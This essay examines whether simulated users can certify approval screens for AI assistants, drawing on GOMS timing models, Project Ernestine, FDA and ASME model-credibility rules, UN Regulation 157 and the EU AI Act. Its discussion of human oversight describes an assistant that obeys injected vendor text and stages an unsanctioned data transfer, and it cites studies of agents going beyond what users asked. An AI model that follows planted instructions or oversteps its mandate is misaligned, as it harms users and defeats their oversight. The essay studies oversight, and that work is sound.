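# Simulated users for testing AI assistant interfaces: what models of human behaviour can and cannot certify

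## What a simulated user is and what it would mean to certify an interface with one

A simulated user is a program that predicts what a person would do at an interface and takes those actions in their place. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built such programs since the early 1980s, at first mostly to estimate how long a task takes. The usual alternative is a usability test, in which real people work through tasks while researchers watch and measure. Simulated users let researchers try out an interface before such a test. They are inexpensive to run, and they do not get tired or learn the interface between trials.

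AI assistants are a harder case for simulated users. An assistant that can send messages, change files and spend money often shows a screen asking the user to approve each action, and this safeguard is only as good as the user's decisions. Testing every version of the screen on people is slow, so it would help a great deal if a simulated user could certify the interface. A simulated user certifies an interface when its output supports a stated claim about the interface well enough to base a release decision on it.

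### The approval screen

The running example is an approval screen, where the user must approve or reject each action an assistant proposes, such as sending a message or changing a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, long worked this way by default, asking before it ran commands or modified files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). A team about to release such a screen would want to know how long users take to decide, whether design A beats design B, and how often users approve an action they should have rejected.

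Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested one set of screens on people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four designs, with 20 people per design. Half of the proposed actions broke an instruction the user had given.

| Design | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
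| Short prompt: a brief description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Detailed prompt: adds the exact arguments, such as file and recipient | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Log screen: adds the user's original instruction and a full history in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Consequence screen: the log screen's facts, arranged around what the action would bring about | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

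Each figure in the table is a level, a quantity for one design or group. A contrast is the difference between two levels. For example, unsafe approvals were 8.3 points lower on the consequence screen than on the log screen.

One scenario from the study shows why people approve so much. A user asks the assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals of supplier invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the assistant asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. With the short prompt, this is a silent fault, meaning that nothing on the screen reveals the assistant's error.

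### Three ways to build a simulated user

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2023) defines every kind of simulated user as a function π that takes the task T, the system S, information about the user U and the interaction history H, and returns an action A. On the approval screen, T might be getting the invoices to the auditor, S the screen with its two buttons and a link to details, U an accountant six months into the job, and H the forty prompts the accountant has already approved that day. The action A is to approve, reject or open the details. People do not do the same thing every time, so π is usually a rule, called a policy, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

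In the oldest method, an analyst writes π by hand, breaking the task into elementary steps, such as a keypress or a glance, and adding up the expected time of each.

A newer approach starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people choose as well as they can within limits of memory, attention, time and knowledge. The textbook chapter *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives the example of searchers who rarely look past the first page of results, because a good enough answer near the top saves the effort of finding the best one. Approving a prompt after reading one line can be sensible in the same way, if nearly every earlier prompt was harmless and reading the rest takes twenty seconds. The modeller specifies the goals and limits, and the computer works out the best policy for an agent with them. This approach is called computational rationality. *Computational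 Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) states its core assumption, that users do what is best for them given their cognitive limits and their experience of the task.

The newest way to simulate a user is to give a language model a description of a person and a task and treat its replies as the user's actions. The designer does not have to write down the user's steps or limits, but this leaves them unstated. The simulated user can also match people poorly. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found a poor match when it repeated a simulated experiment with human participants.

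### Doing what the author intended, and matching people

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification, which checks whether the program correctly implements its author's model, from validation, which checks whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Suppose a simulated user is meant to forget one earlier step in ten. If the code does that, it passes verification. It could still fail validation when compared with people, who may forget one in three, or may never have read the step at all.

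A simulated user's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches that of the people it represents, and no single number captures it. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) says that modellers must establish validity separately for each question they put to a model, since a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Sargent also wants the acceptable range of accuracy set before development starts or very early in it, and prefers that the model's users or an independent third party judge validity, rather than its developers. This advice is especially relevant to a company that writes both the approval screen and the simulated user that tests it. A simulated user's validity can be judged only for a specified context of use, meaning the exact question, population, tasks and interface for which its output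 is to serve as evidence.

### Five claims of rising difficulty

The easiest claim to support with a simulated user is that an interface has a fault. Suppose the simulated user presses Enter to dismiss a notice, and the keypress lands on an Approve button that has just appeared underneath. One run is enough to establish the fault, because a developer can replay it and see the problem. It hardly matters whether the simulated user resembles any real person. But ten thousand clean runs establish only that this simulated user did not hit a fault.

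To support a claim that design A is faster than design B, a simulated user has to get the difference between their times right. Balog and Zhai point out that this kind of relative comparison is a weaker requirement than measuring a system's actual utility. If the true times are t_A and t_B and the simulator's errors are e_A and e_B, the simulated difference is (t_A − t_B) + (e_A − e_B). A simulated user that is three seconds too slow on both screens therefore still gives the right difference. Driving simulators can work in a similar way. Drivers' speeds in the simulator differ from their speeds on a real road, but a distracting task shifts both in the same direction.

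But errors cancel only when they are the same for both designs, and they may not be. The log screen and the consequence screen hold identical facts, so a model that assumed a fixed time per fact would predict no difference between them. People were about 5.4 seconds faster on the consequence screen (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0), probably because they no longer had to piece the history together.

Designers can wrongly predict which of two interfaces will work better. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others wrote standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for categories such as spending and deleting. Contrary to what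 one would expect, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than separate decisions did, largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. A test with a simulated user built on the assumption that people set firm rules could easily have ranked the two designs in the wrong order.

Claiming that a level lies within a margin is harder still, because any bias in the simulator directly biases the result. Human levels also vary widely between contexts. Hossain and colleagues found that people shown the short prompt approved 55% of unsafe actions. When people in Yan's study reviewed each action separately, they let through about 40% of the overreach. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command that the experimenters had inserted into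 one prompt of a coding session. The three studies differ in their participants, in what counts as a bad action and in how common bad actions were. A simulated user tuned to one of them could be wrong by tens of percentage points on another.

A certificate might also claim that a rare harmful error stays below a bound, for example that users approve an unrecoverable deletion in fewer than one session in a thousand. If n independent sessions pass without the error, they rule out an error rate of p at 95% confidence once (1 − p)^n falls below 0.05, which takes roughly 3/p sessions, or about 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand. A simulated user can produce 3,000 sessions overnight, but the bound then applies only to the simulated user. If the model leaves out the lapse that causes the error in people, such as approving out of habit while on the phone, more runs make the estimate of the simulated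 user's error rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in people.

The hardest claim to certify is that a human overseer will catch errors in service. An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's actions and stops the wrong ones, and a simulated overseer is a model of that person. The claim covers months of routine use and failures that, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can fully list in advance, because developers build agents to act flexibly without step-by-step instructions. Overseers also change with exposure. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompt with an automated check, and its testers were not working on their own code, so the exact rates may not apply to developers whose own work is at risk. Overseers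 can also miss errors for reasons other than inattention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an agent's recorded steps missed small errors with large effects.

### What a complete claim contains

"The approval screen is safe" is too vague to certify. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), a standard on assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property, limits the uncertainty about it, and names the conditions and the period for which it applies. For an interface this comes down to six parts. With invented figures, a claim about the approval screen might run as follows:

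- Interface: the consequence screen, in one fixed version, with one fixed version of the assistant behind it.
- Population: office staff without programming experience who have used the assistant for at least a month.
- Tasks: email and shared documents, up to 100 prompts a day, with one proposed action in fifty breaking an instruction the user gave.
- Quantity: the share of those violating actions that users approve.
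- Margin: below 10%.
- Confidence: 95%, until either version changes.

None of the four designs in the table comes near this margin, since even the best let through 24.2% of violating actions. To show that it meets the margin, a better design would need a test with at least 29 violating actions and no approvals (0.9^29 is just under 0.05). If one prompt in fifty contains a violation, that takes about 1,450 prompts, and more in practice because decisions by the same person resemble one another.

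A simulated user could supply those prompts in minutes. Its result would bear on the claim only if we also knew the gap between simulated and human approval rates in the same context of use, because the human rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus that gap. The simulated rate can be estimated by running more simulations, but estimating the gap requires data from people or a very good argument that earlier comparisons with people carry over. The human data can also be too imprecise to test a simulator. Hossain and colleagues estimated the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between the consequence screen and the log screen at −7.9 points, with an interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the data would fit both a simulator that predicted a large improvement and one that predicted none.

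### The 2022 case for simulation

Murray-Smith, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Simulation Can Do for HCI Research* that the field of human-computer interaction should use simulation more. They point out that older engineering fields test designs in simulation long before anyone builds a prototype, and argue that human-computer interaction has been slow to follow.

Their first reason is the time and number of participants that tests with people require. Many designs have settings that nobody can tune by experiment. One of their examples is a navigation aid that gives pedestrians feedback when they point a device to within a certain angle of their target. The best width for this angular window depends on how uncertain the sensors are. Researchers found good widths by simulating pedestrians as rational agents, because tests with people would have needed many large groups. The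 argument is strong for a team with two hundred variants of the screen, but weaker for a single comparison. The 80 volunteers who tried the four approval designs gave about 20 minutes each, under 27 hours in all.

They also point to people who are hard to recruit, such as people with disabilities. There may be few of them in any one place, and a study can take them longer and demand more effort. Simulation can rule out bad options before these participants have to try them. But a team that cannot recruit enough people from a group to test an interface will also struggle to recruit enough to validate a model of that group, so simulated users are likely to be least reliable for the people who are hardest to recruit.

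They expect that in many cases extensive experiments will take so much money or time, or expose participants to so much discomfort or physical, emotional or ethical risk, that it will be "impractical or unethical to avoid" simulation. In some domains, such as work with vulnerable users, they think people may come to regard a human experiment as unethical unless the researchers have first done everything they can to reduce uncertainty about its outcome. Testing an approval screen seldom raises the problem in this form, because an experimenter can display a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did.

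Murray-Smith and colleagues list the standard objections themselves. Models are expensive and complicated to build, and many researchers think an ordinary usability test is quicker and more valuable. Critics also say that models leave out the physical and social setting and cannot represent the complexity of human thought and perception, above all because behaviour is so sensitive to details of context. Murray-Smith and colleagues reply that investment in models will save time and money by streamlining development. They concede much of the objection about context, writing that researchers have learned over fifty years that details matter and that both the user and the context can change behaviour significantly. They regard a mismatch between model and data as useful because it shows researchers where they need better theory or more measurements. That is a good answer for a research programme,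 but a team with a release date needs to know how large the mismatch is on its own screen. The role they propose for simulation in usability work is also more modest than certification, since they want model-based evaluation to come before tests with end users and say that traditional user testing "has its place".

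## What regulators accept from a human model, and where they require people

Regulators who approve medical devices, cars and nuclear control rooms accept a good deal of simulation as evidence about materials, bodies and vehicles. But to judge whether people will operate a product safely, they mostly still ask for tests with people.

### The credibility procedure for medical device models

The most developed procedure covers computer models that manufacturers submit as evidence about medical devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set it out in the standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in non-binding guidance, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023). Credibility here means trust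 in a model's predictions, and manufacturers need more evidence to establish it when relying on the model carries more risk.

The manufacturer starts by stating the question of interest, which is the decision or concern the model will help to settle. The question has to be narrow and about the real world. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA staff called "is the device safe" too broad and suggested asking whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst loading expected (FDA, 2024). For the approval screen, a narrow enough question is whether office staff approve fewer than 10% of the actions that break their instructions.

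The next step is the context of use, where V&V 40 emphasizes the model's role in answering the question and what other evidence will count. For example, two teams might have the same question about the approval screen. Team A uses a simulated user to cut 200 variants to three, then tests those three on people. Team B releases whichever variant has the lowest simulated approval rate.

The teams differ in model influence, which is the weight of the model relative to other evidence. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample scale from "none" to "high", where "high" means that no other evidence supports the decision. Team B is at the top of this scale, and Team A is near the bottom because its test with people decides the release. A bad simulated user might lead Team A to discard its best variant, but it would not put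 an unsafe screen into service.

Decision consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong answer, combining the severity of each possible harm with its probability. The FDA tells manufacturers to assess it without considering how they use the model, so it is the same for both teams. A team with an approval screen would need its own severity scale, perhaps running from an email sent too early to the deletion of the only copy of a file. The probability can be high. With the figures in the sample claim (100 prompts a day, one violation in fifty, 10% of them approved), each user approves an average of one violating action every five working days.

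Influence and consequence together give the model risk, and the manufacturer sets its evidence goals to match. The FDA guidance lists eight kinds of evidence. Several of them carry over to a simulated user:

- Code verification checks for software bugs.
- Calibration evidence shows that the model fits the data its developers tuned it to. It can support a model's credibility but does not replace validation.
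- Validation compares the model with data its developers did not use to build it. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, stress that there is no validation at all without such comparison data.

For each activity, the manufacturer lists levels of rigour, such as testing one sample, several, or a statistically relevant number, and picks one that suits the risk. Team A could justify much less rigour than Team B, which would need to compare the simulated user with many people, on screens not used to fit it.

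The manufacturer also has to consider applicability, meaning how close the validation conditions are to the context of use. A simulated user of the approval screen could easily fail here, even if it matched the volunteers of Hossain and colleagues perfectly. Those volunteers judged only a dozen actions, half of them violations. An office worker who sees 100 prompts a day, two of them violations, has much less reason to stay alert, so a match with the volunteers is weak evidence of how that worker would respond to the hundredth prompt.

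Finally, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence is adequate, both when planning it and after seeing the results. The FDA recommends bringing the plan to the agency before carrying it out. Brent Craven of the FDA said in the webinar that even V&V 40 does not give a numerical score for a model's credibility, and that the case for a model often depends on a justification that is "somewhat subjective sometimes". That subjectivity is tolerable when an FDA reviewer reads the justification, but a software company has to find its own reviewer.

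### How far the procedure reaches

V&V 40 covers physics-based models, and the worked example in ASME (2026) concerns a fatigue test on part of a knee implant. The 2023 guidance covers models built from first principles and excludes statistical and machine-learning models. A language model simulating a user is therefore out of scope, and a hand-written or computed policy for a person's choices is at best a poor fit. A team can follow the same steps, but it cannot claim that the FDA has accepted this kind of model.

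The steps themselves seem to apply to other kinds of model. In January 2025 the FDA proposed draft guidance for AI models used in drug submissions. Its seven steps, as summarised in Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025), again start with the question, the context of use and the model's risk.

In medical simulation, the closest equivalent of a simulated user is what Aycock and colleagues call the clinician model. This is the part of a simulated clinical trial that chooses the virtual device's size and where to implant it in each virtual patient. Developers can write rules for these choices, ask real clinicians to make them, or do both. Aycock and colleagues warn that if this part is wrong, the simulated trial could differ significantly from a real one even when every physical part is right. They suggest having the model predict, blind, where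 a clinician will place the device in a particular patient, and then comparing the prediction with what happened. An equivalent test for the approval screen would have the simulated user predict which prompts a particular person will approve before that person sees them. Aycock and colleagues are offering technical suggestions rather than FDA policy, and they note that the 2023 guidance does not address the credibility of rule-based models.

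FDA reviewer Finn Donaldson said at the webinar that a manufacturer could in theory get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulation alone, but that it would be "a hard road to travel", since the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision would both be at or near their maximum. Donaldson thought it would be easier to combine real clinical data with simulated data, an approach that also exists for simulated users.

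### A model driver inside a car regulation

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car in its lane without the driver's continuous input. It has been in force since January 2021, and UN (2020) treaty records list 57 parties to it. In situations that its detailed rules do not cover, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, according to the 2021 text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria.

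Nobody can test a car against that phrase without numbers, and an annex to the regulation supplies them in the form of driver models. The original model works as follows when another car cuts in from the next lane:

1. The model driver perceives a risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
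4. It reaches full braking, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds later.

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before the model driver starts to brake, and by about 10 metres in all before the speeds match. If the gap is 12 metres when the model driver perceives the cut-in, the model driver avoids the crash. The crash therefore counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too. If the gap is 7 metres, the model driver crashes, so the system only has to make the collision less severe. Later amendments added a second model, which brakes progressively as the danger grows.

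The model driver is a benchmark for the vehicle. The regulators chose a standard of driving and wrote it down as a set of parameters. The model does not predict what any particular driver would do, so the fact that many drivers look at their phones is not an objection to the regulation.

Calling a modelled driver "competent and careful" is still a claim about people. Researchers tested it by running both models through 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary traffic, all involving a car cutting in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in several situations where they had not. The other braked much earlier than they did. So even a short emergency with one sensible response was hard to model well, and both models were in the regulation before anyone had validated them against people in real emergencies.

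A team could apply a benchmark of this kind to an approval screen by specifying a model reviewer that reads every line and compares it with the user's original instruction, and requiring that this reviewer catch every planted violation. In the invoice scenario, the model reviewer would miss the silent fault on the short prompt, and the team would know that the design was to blame. If the reviewer caught the violation on the consequence screen, that would show only that a careful person could catch it. Any unsafe actions that real people approved on that screen would still be just as much of a problem.

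### Where people must take part

The FDA has separate guidance for medical device interfaces, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It recommends that manufacturers finish development with a validation test whenever mistakes in using the device could cause serious harm. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists changes to definitions, documentation and a reporting appendix, but describes the overall process as largely unchanged.

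The guidance calls the usual form of this test "simulated-use" testing, a term easily confused with "simulated user". Real participants use the device in a simulated situation. For example, a nurse might operate an infusion pump on a manikin, with alarms sounding and other work to do. The test must use the final design and include every task where an error could cause serious harm. Participants may not think aloud, because people do not do that in ordinary use. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in rare cases such as equipment that only they service.

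The FDA sets a general minimum of 15 participants, or 15 from each group if the device has several distinct user groups. Groups are distinct when their tasks differ or when their characteristics would probably change how they use the device, as with professionals and lay users. An approval screen meant for both programmers and office staff would need at least 30 people under this rule.

The number 15 comes from an experiment by Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew repeated samples from them. Samples of 5 people found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. With 15 people the average rose to 97% and the worst sample found 90%. The FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the right sample size for a specific device.

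A test of this size cannot establish a low error rate. If 15 people perform a task without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence (0.82^15 is about 0.05). The FDA's guidance instead describes validation as mainly qualitative. The manufacturer observes errors, interviews participants about the causes, changes the design and tests again. In one hypothetical example, people skip the disinfectant wipe before a blood glucose test even though they have read the warning and understand the risk. They explain that "that's just not how I do it". A modeller who assumed that informed users follow instructions would not have predicted this.

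Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review applicants' control rooms using *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, current revision by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). One stage, integrated system validation, tests the performance of the equipment, software and personnel together. Whole crews work through normal operations and emergencies in a full control-room simulator while evaluators measure the state of the plant and the crew's actions, workload and awareness of the situation.

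NUREG-0711 calls for participants who represent the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators rather than engineers or training staff. Members of the design organisation and people who took part in earlier evaluations of the design may not participate, and applicants should not choose crews for being especially good. The crew must be real people, but they work on a computer model of the plant, which the applicant must show behaves like the real one.

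### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the legal text most relevant to the approval screen. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which generally include systems for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. An assistant is not high-risk merely because it can send email. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

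The article does not specify a test method, a number of participants or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. The Act's article on risk management requires testing against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but the provider chooses both. Neither article rules out evidence from simulated users or gives it any particular weight. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study could reject any action, yet they approved many unsafe ones. The text does not settle whether that counts as effective oversight.

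Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already under EU safety law from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text.

### What separates the two groups of cases

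The severity of the harm does not explain where regulators require people. A fractured implant and a wrongly set infusion pump can both kill a patient, yet the FDA will consider a simulation of the fracture but expects real nurses to operate the pump in tests. UN Regulation 157 contains a simulated driver, even though car crashes also kill people.

The cases differ in what the regulator does not yet know. For the implant, it is how metal behaves under load, which engineers can predict with governing equations and check on a test bench. For automated lane keeping, it is how the vehicle behaves, and the driver model only sets the standard the vehicle has to meet. For the pump and the control room, it is what people will do. The FDA guidance says that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many use errors "cannot be anticipated until device use is simulated and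 observed". A simulated user can combine the tendencies it got from its developers or from data in ways that surprise the developers, but it may still lack the habit that causes an error on a new screen.

The approval screen is in the same category as the pump. Its purpose is to get a person to stop a bad action, so the person's behaviour is what has to be tested.

Simulated users could still help before and after the test with people. Early in development, the FDA encourages task analysis and expert review to find hazards and decide what the final test must cover, and a simulated user could help with both. For products that have already passed, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that manufacturers who modify a device can now consider submitting a written rationale instead of new validation testing, even when the change affects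 critical tasks. They need objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work. A team that had tested its approval screen on people and then changed the layout could try to use a simulated user to make a similar argument, provided the simulated user had already predicted how people respond to changes of that kind.

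## Predicting how long an expert takes

Regulators ask for tests with real people when they need to know what people will do. Within that question, models have been most successful at predicting how long a practised person takes to complete a familiar procedure. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed the method for making these predictions in the early 1980s. It needs only a specification of the interface, so a designer can use it before there is anything to test.

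### From a model of the mind to a sum of seconds

Card, Moran and Newell started from a simplified model of the mind called the Model Human Processor. A perceptual processor takes in what is on the screen, a cognitive processor decides what to do, and a motor processor moves the hands and eyes. Each works in cycles, which the course notes for MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* put at typically 100 milliseconds for perception and 70 milliseconds for each of the other two. Pressing a key when a light comes on takes one cycle of each, or about 240 milliseconds. The extremes of the psychological studies behind these figures would put the same response anywhere from 105 to 470 milliseconds.

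GOMS applies this picture to a particular task. The letters stand for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, which John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, define along these lines:

- A goal is what the user has to accomplish, such as dealing with an approval prompt.
- An operator is an action that the analyst does not break down any further, such as a click or a glance. Each operator has a duration.
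- A method is a sequence of operators that achieves the goal. One method for the prompt is to approve it at once. Another is to open the details, read them and then decide.
- A selection rule picks the method when there is more than one. John and Kieras give the example of a writer who marks and deletes a phrase longer than eight characters but backspaces through a shorter one.

On the approval screen, a selection rule might be "open the details if the action sends a file outside the company". The analyst writes this rule, so a GOMS model of the screen begins with an assumption about whether the user checks the details, which is what the team most needs to find out.

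The keystroke-level model is the simplest member of the GOMS family. The analyst picks one method, lists its physical actions, adds any waiting time, inserts a mental operator wherever the user must pause to think, and sums the standard times. The table gives two published sets of these times, from Kieras's *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (1993) and DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*.

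| Operator | Kieras | DePaul University |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key | 0.28 s for an average typist | 0.2 s |
| Click the mouse button | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Point at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Mental preparation | 1.2 s | 1.35 s |

Kieras calls the choice and placement of mental operators the hardest part of the method. In one of his examples, an experienced user drags a file to the trash in 5.9 seconds, with two mental operators. A new user needs seven, mostly to find things on the screen and to check that each step has worked. At 1.2 seconds each, the five extra operators roughly double the time. Kieras adds that experienced users sometimes make errors because they skip these checks, but the model includes only the time saved, not the errors.

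In the original laboratory experiments, which covered a variety of tasks and systems, the model's standard error was 21%. Counting only keystrokes more than doubled the error. Later work has generally treated a 20% error as acceptable, according to *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026). This is consistent with John and Kieras's aim for engineering models of this kind, which is at least 80% accuracy for less than a fifth of the effort of building and testing a prototype.

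Researchers are still adapting the method. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the method's split between mental preparation and physical action to compare what a text-based interface requires of people and of AI agents, but it does not add up the parts to estimate a total time.

### Timing the approval screen

Suppose a user whose hand is already on the mouse approves a prompt. With the DePaul times, deciding, pointing and clicking take 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 seconds. A user who opens the details first does all three twice, which takes 5.3 seconds. If the details are 150 words long and the user reads 240 words a minute, reading adds 37.5 seconds.

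| What the user does | One prompt | Forty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approves at once | 2.65 s | 1 min 46 s |
| Opens the details but does not read them | 5.3 s | 3 min 32 s |
| Opens the details and reads them | 42.8 s | 28 min 32 s |

Oversight takes this user nearly half an hour a day, almost all of it spent reading. The reading time comes from an assumed speed of 240 words a minute, not from the keystroke-level model. A user who skims at twice that speed needs 16 minutes for the forty prompts, and one who reads at half the speed, comparing each line with the original instruction, needs about 54. The model's mental operator cannot be used to estimate reading time, because Kieras intends it for routine pauses of about a second, such as remembering a file name, and expressly excludes problem-solving. John and Kieras put understanding a text towards the complex end of what users do, and say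 that engineering models cannot yet cover that whole range.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16.3 seconds on even the short prompt, about six times the calculated 2.65 seconds. They were new to the screen, so this isn't a fair test of a model of experts. But it suggests that people spend most of their time at an approval prompt on something other than pointing and clicking.

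For comparing designs that call for very different kinds of thinking, Kieras suggests that the analyst leave the thinking out and imagine that the user has the results written on a yellow pad. For the approval screen, the pad would have "approve" or "reject" written on it, and the model would predict how long it takes to carry out a decision that has already been made.

### Project Ernestine

The best-known field test of a GOMS model took place at New England Telephone, which was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, the people who answered when a caller dialled 0. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year. The new workstation displayed a full screen 0.88 seconds faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. A simple calculation that counted all these savings in full predicted that calls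 would be 18.6% shorter.

In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) modelled 15 types of call on both the old and new workstations. They based the models of the old workstation on videotapes of experienced operators, and those of the new one on the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. Operators listen, type and read at the same time, so adding up the steps overestimates how long a call takes. For one calling-card call, the sum was 17.85 seconds, but the real call took 13. Gray and colleagues therefore used CPM-GOMS, a variant of GOMS that arranges the steps like tasks in a project plan and finds the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines the total time. Shortening a step that is not on this path does not shorten the call.

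The models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. NYNEX had already scheduled a four-month trial, in which 24 operators used each workstation to handle real calls. The new one was 0.65 seconds slower, or 3.4%, which would have cost almost $2 million a year.

The charts also show why the simple calculation failed. An operator has to read the first line on the screen before greeting the caller, and the new workstation displayed that line 0.57 seconds later than the old one, even though it finished the whole screen sooner. This delay was on the critical path of every call. Many of the keystrokes the new workstation eliminated had never lengthened calls, because operators made them during the conversation. In one type of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning but added one at the end, when the operator had nothing else to wait for,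 so the call took longer despite needing fewer keystrokes.

The models were less precise than the agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 suggests. For individual call types on the old workstation, the predictions ranged from 63% too long to 49% too short, and eight of the 15 were off by more than 20%. Much of this error averaged out across call types, leaving the weighted predictions about 4.3% too low. That remaining error was nearly the same for both workstations, so it almost cancelled out when they were compared. The models correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 call types.

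The job also suited the method unusually well. Operators handled hundreds of calls a day and made few errors, partly because the workstation would not release a call until they had entered all the necessary information. Their procedures were so fixed that the analysts hardly needed selection rules. Even so, Gray and colleagues compared the models only with the last three months of the trial, because operators were still learning the new workstation during the first month. The approval screen is just as repetitive, but its user can choose between methods at every prompt.

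### What ACT-R adds

A keystroke-level model is a sum that an analyst can do on paper. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program that implements a general theory of how people see, remember, decide and act. The modeller writes the knowledge needed for a task as if-then rules. The program applies one rule at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds by default. Separate modules move simulated eyes and hands and retrieve facts from memory. Retrieval is faster for facts the model has used often or recently, and it can fail.

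A user simulated in ACT-R could therefore be slow to recall an instruction or forget it, which a sum of operator times cannot represent. For example, if the accountant asked for summary totals only and thirty prompts have gone by since, the model might recall that instruction slowly or not at all.

Building such a model takes skill, but some tools automate part of the work. With CogTool, a designer demonstrates a task on mock-up screens, and the software inserts the mental operators according to fixed rules and runs the resulting keystroke-level model in ACT-R. A more recent example, *ATIM* (2026), predicts how long operators take to act in digital nuclear control rooms. Its inputs are features of the interface, such as how much a target stands out and how easily the operator could confuse it with something else. It has separate parameters for novices and experienced users, fitted to data.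 It predicted times well on data not used for fitting, but its parameters do not show how quickly a novice becomes experienced.

A modeller using ACT-R still has to write the rules, including any rule for opening the details. ACT-R can learn from rewards which of these rules to select more often, while newer models compute the whole policy from the user's goals and limits.

### When suggestions cost more time than they save

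Timing models can also show when an assistant's help takes more time than it saves. *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models* (Kristensson and Müllners, 2021) studies phone keyboards that suggest the word a user is typing. Accepting a suggestion saves keystrokes, but looking at the suggestions takes time even when the right word is not there. The paper's method, envelope analysis, computes performance across a range of settings, so a designer can see how good or bad it could get. Kristensson and Müllners do not claim to predict what any actual user will do.

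They vary two times, 0.26 seconds to press a key and 0.45 seconds to react to a suggestion in the baseline case. They also vary the probability that a suggestion is right. This is possible because the simulation copies out known phrases, so the program can supply the correct word as often as the experimenter likes and leave the other guesses to an ordinary language model. Three more parameters describe the user's strategy:

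- the shortest word for which the user looks at suggestions at all (2 to 10 letters)
- the number of letters the user types before looking (0 to 4)
- the point at which the user gives up on suggestions and types the rest of the word (1 to 5)

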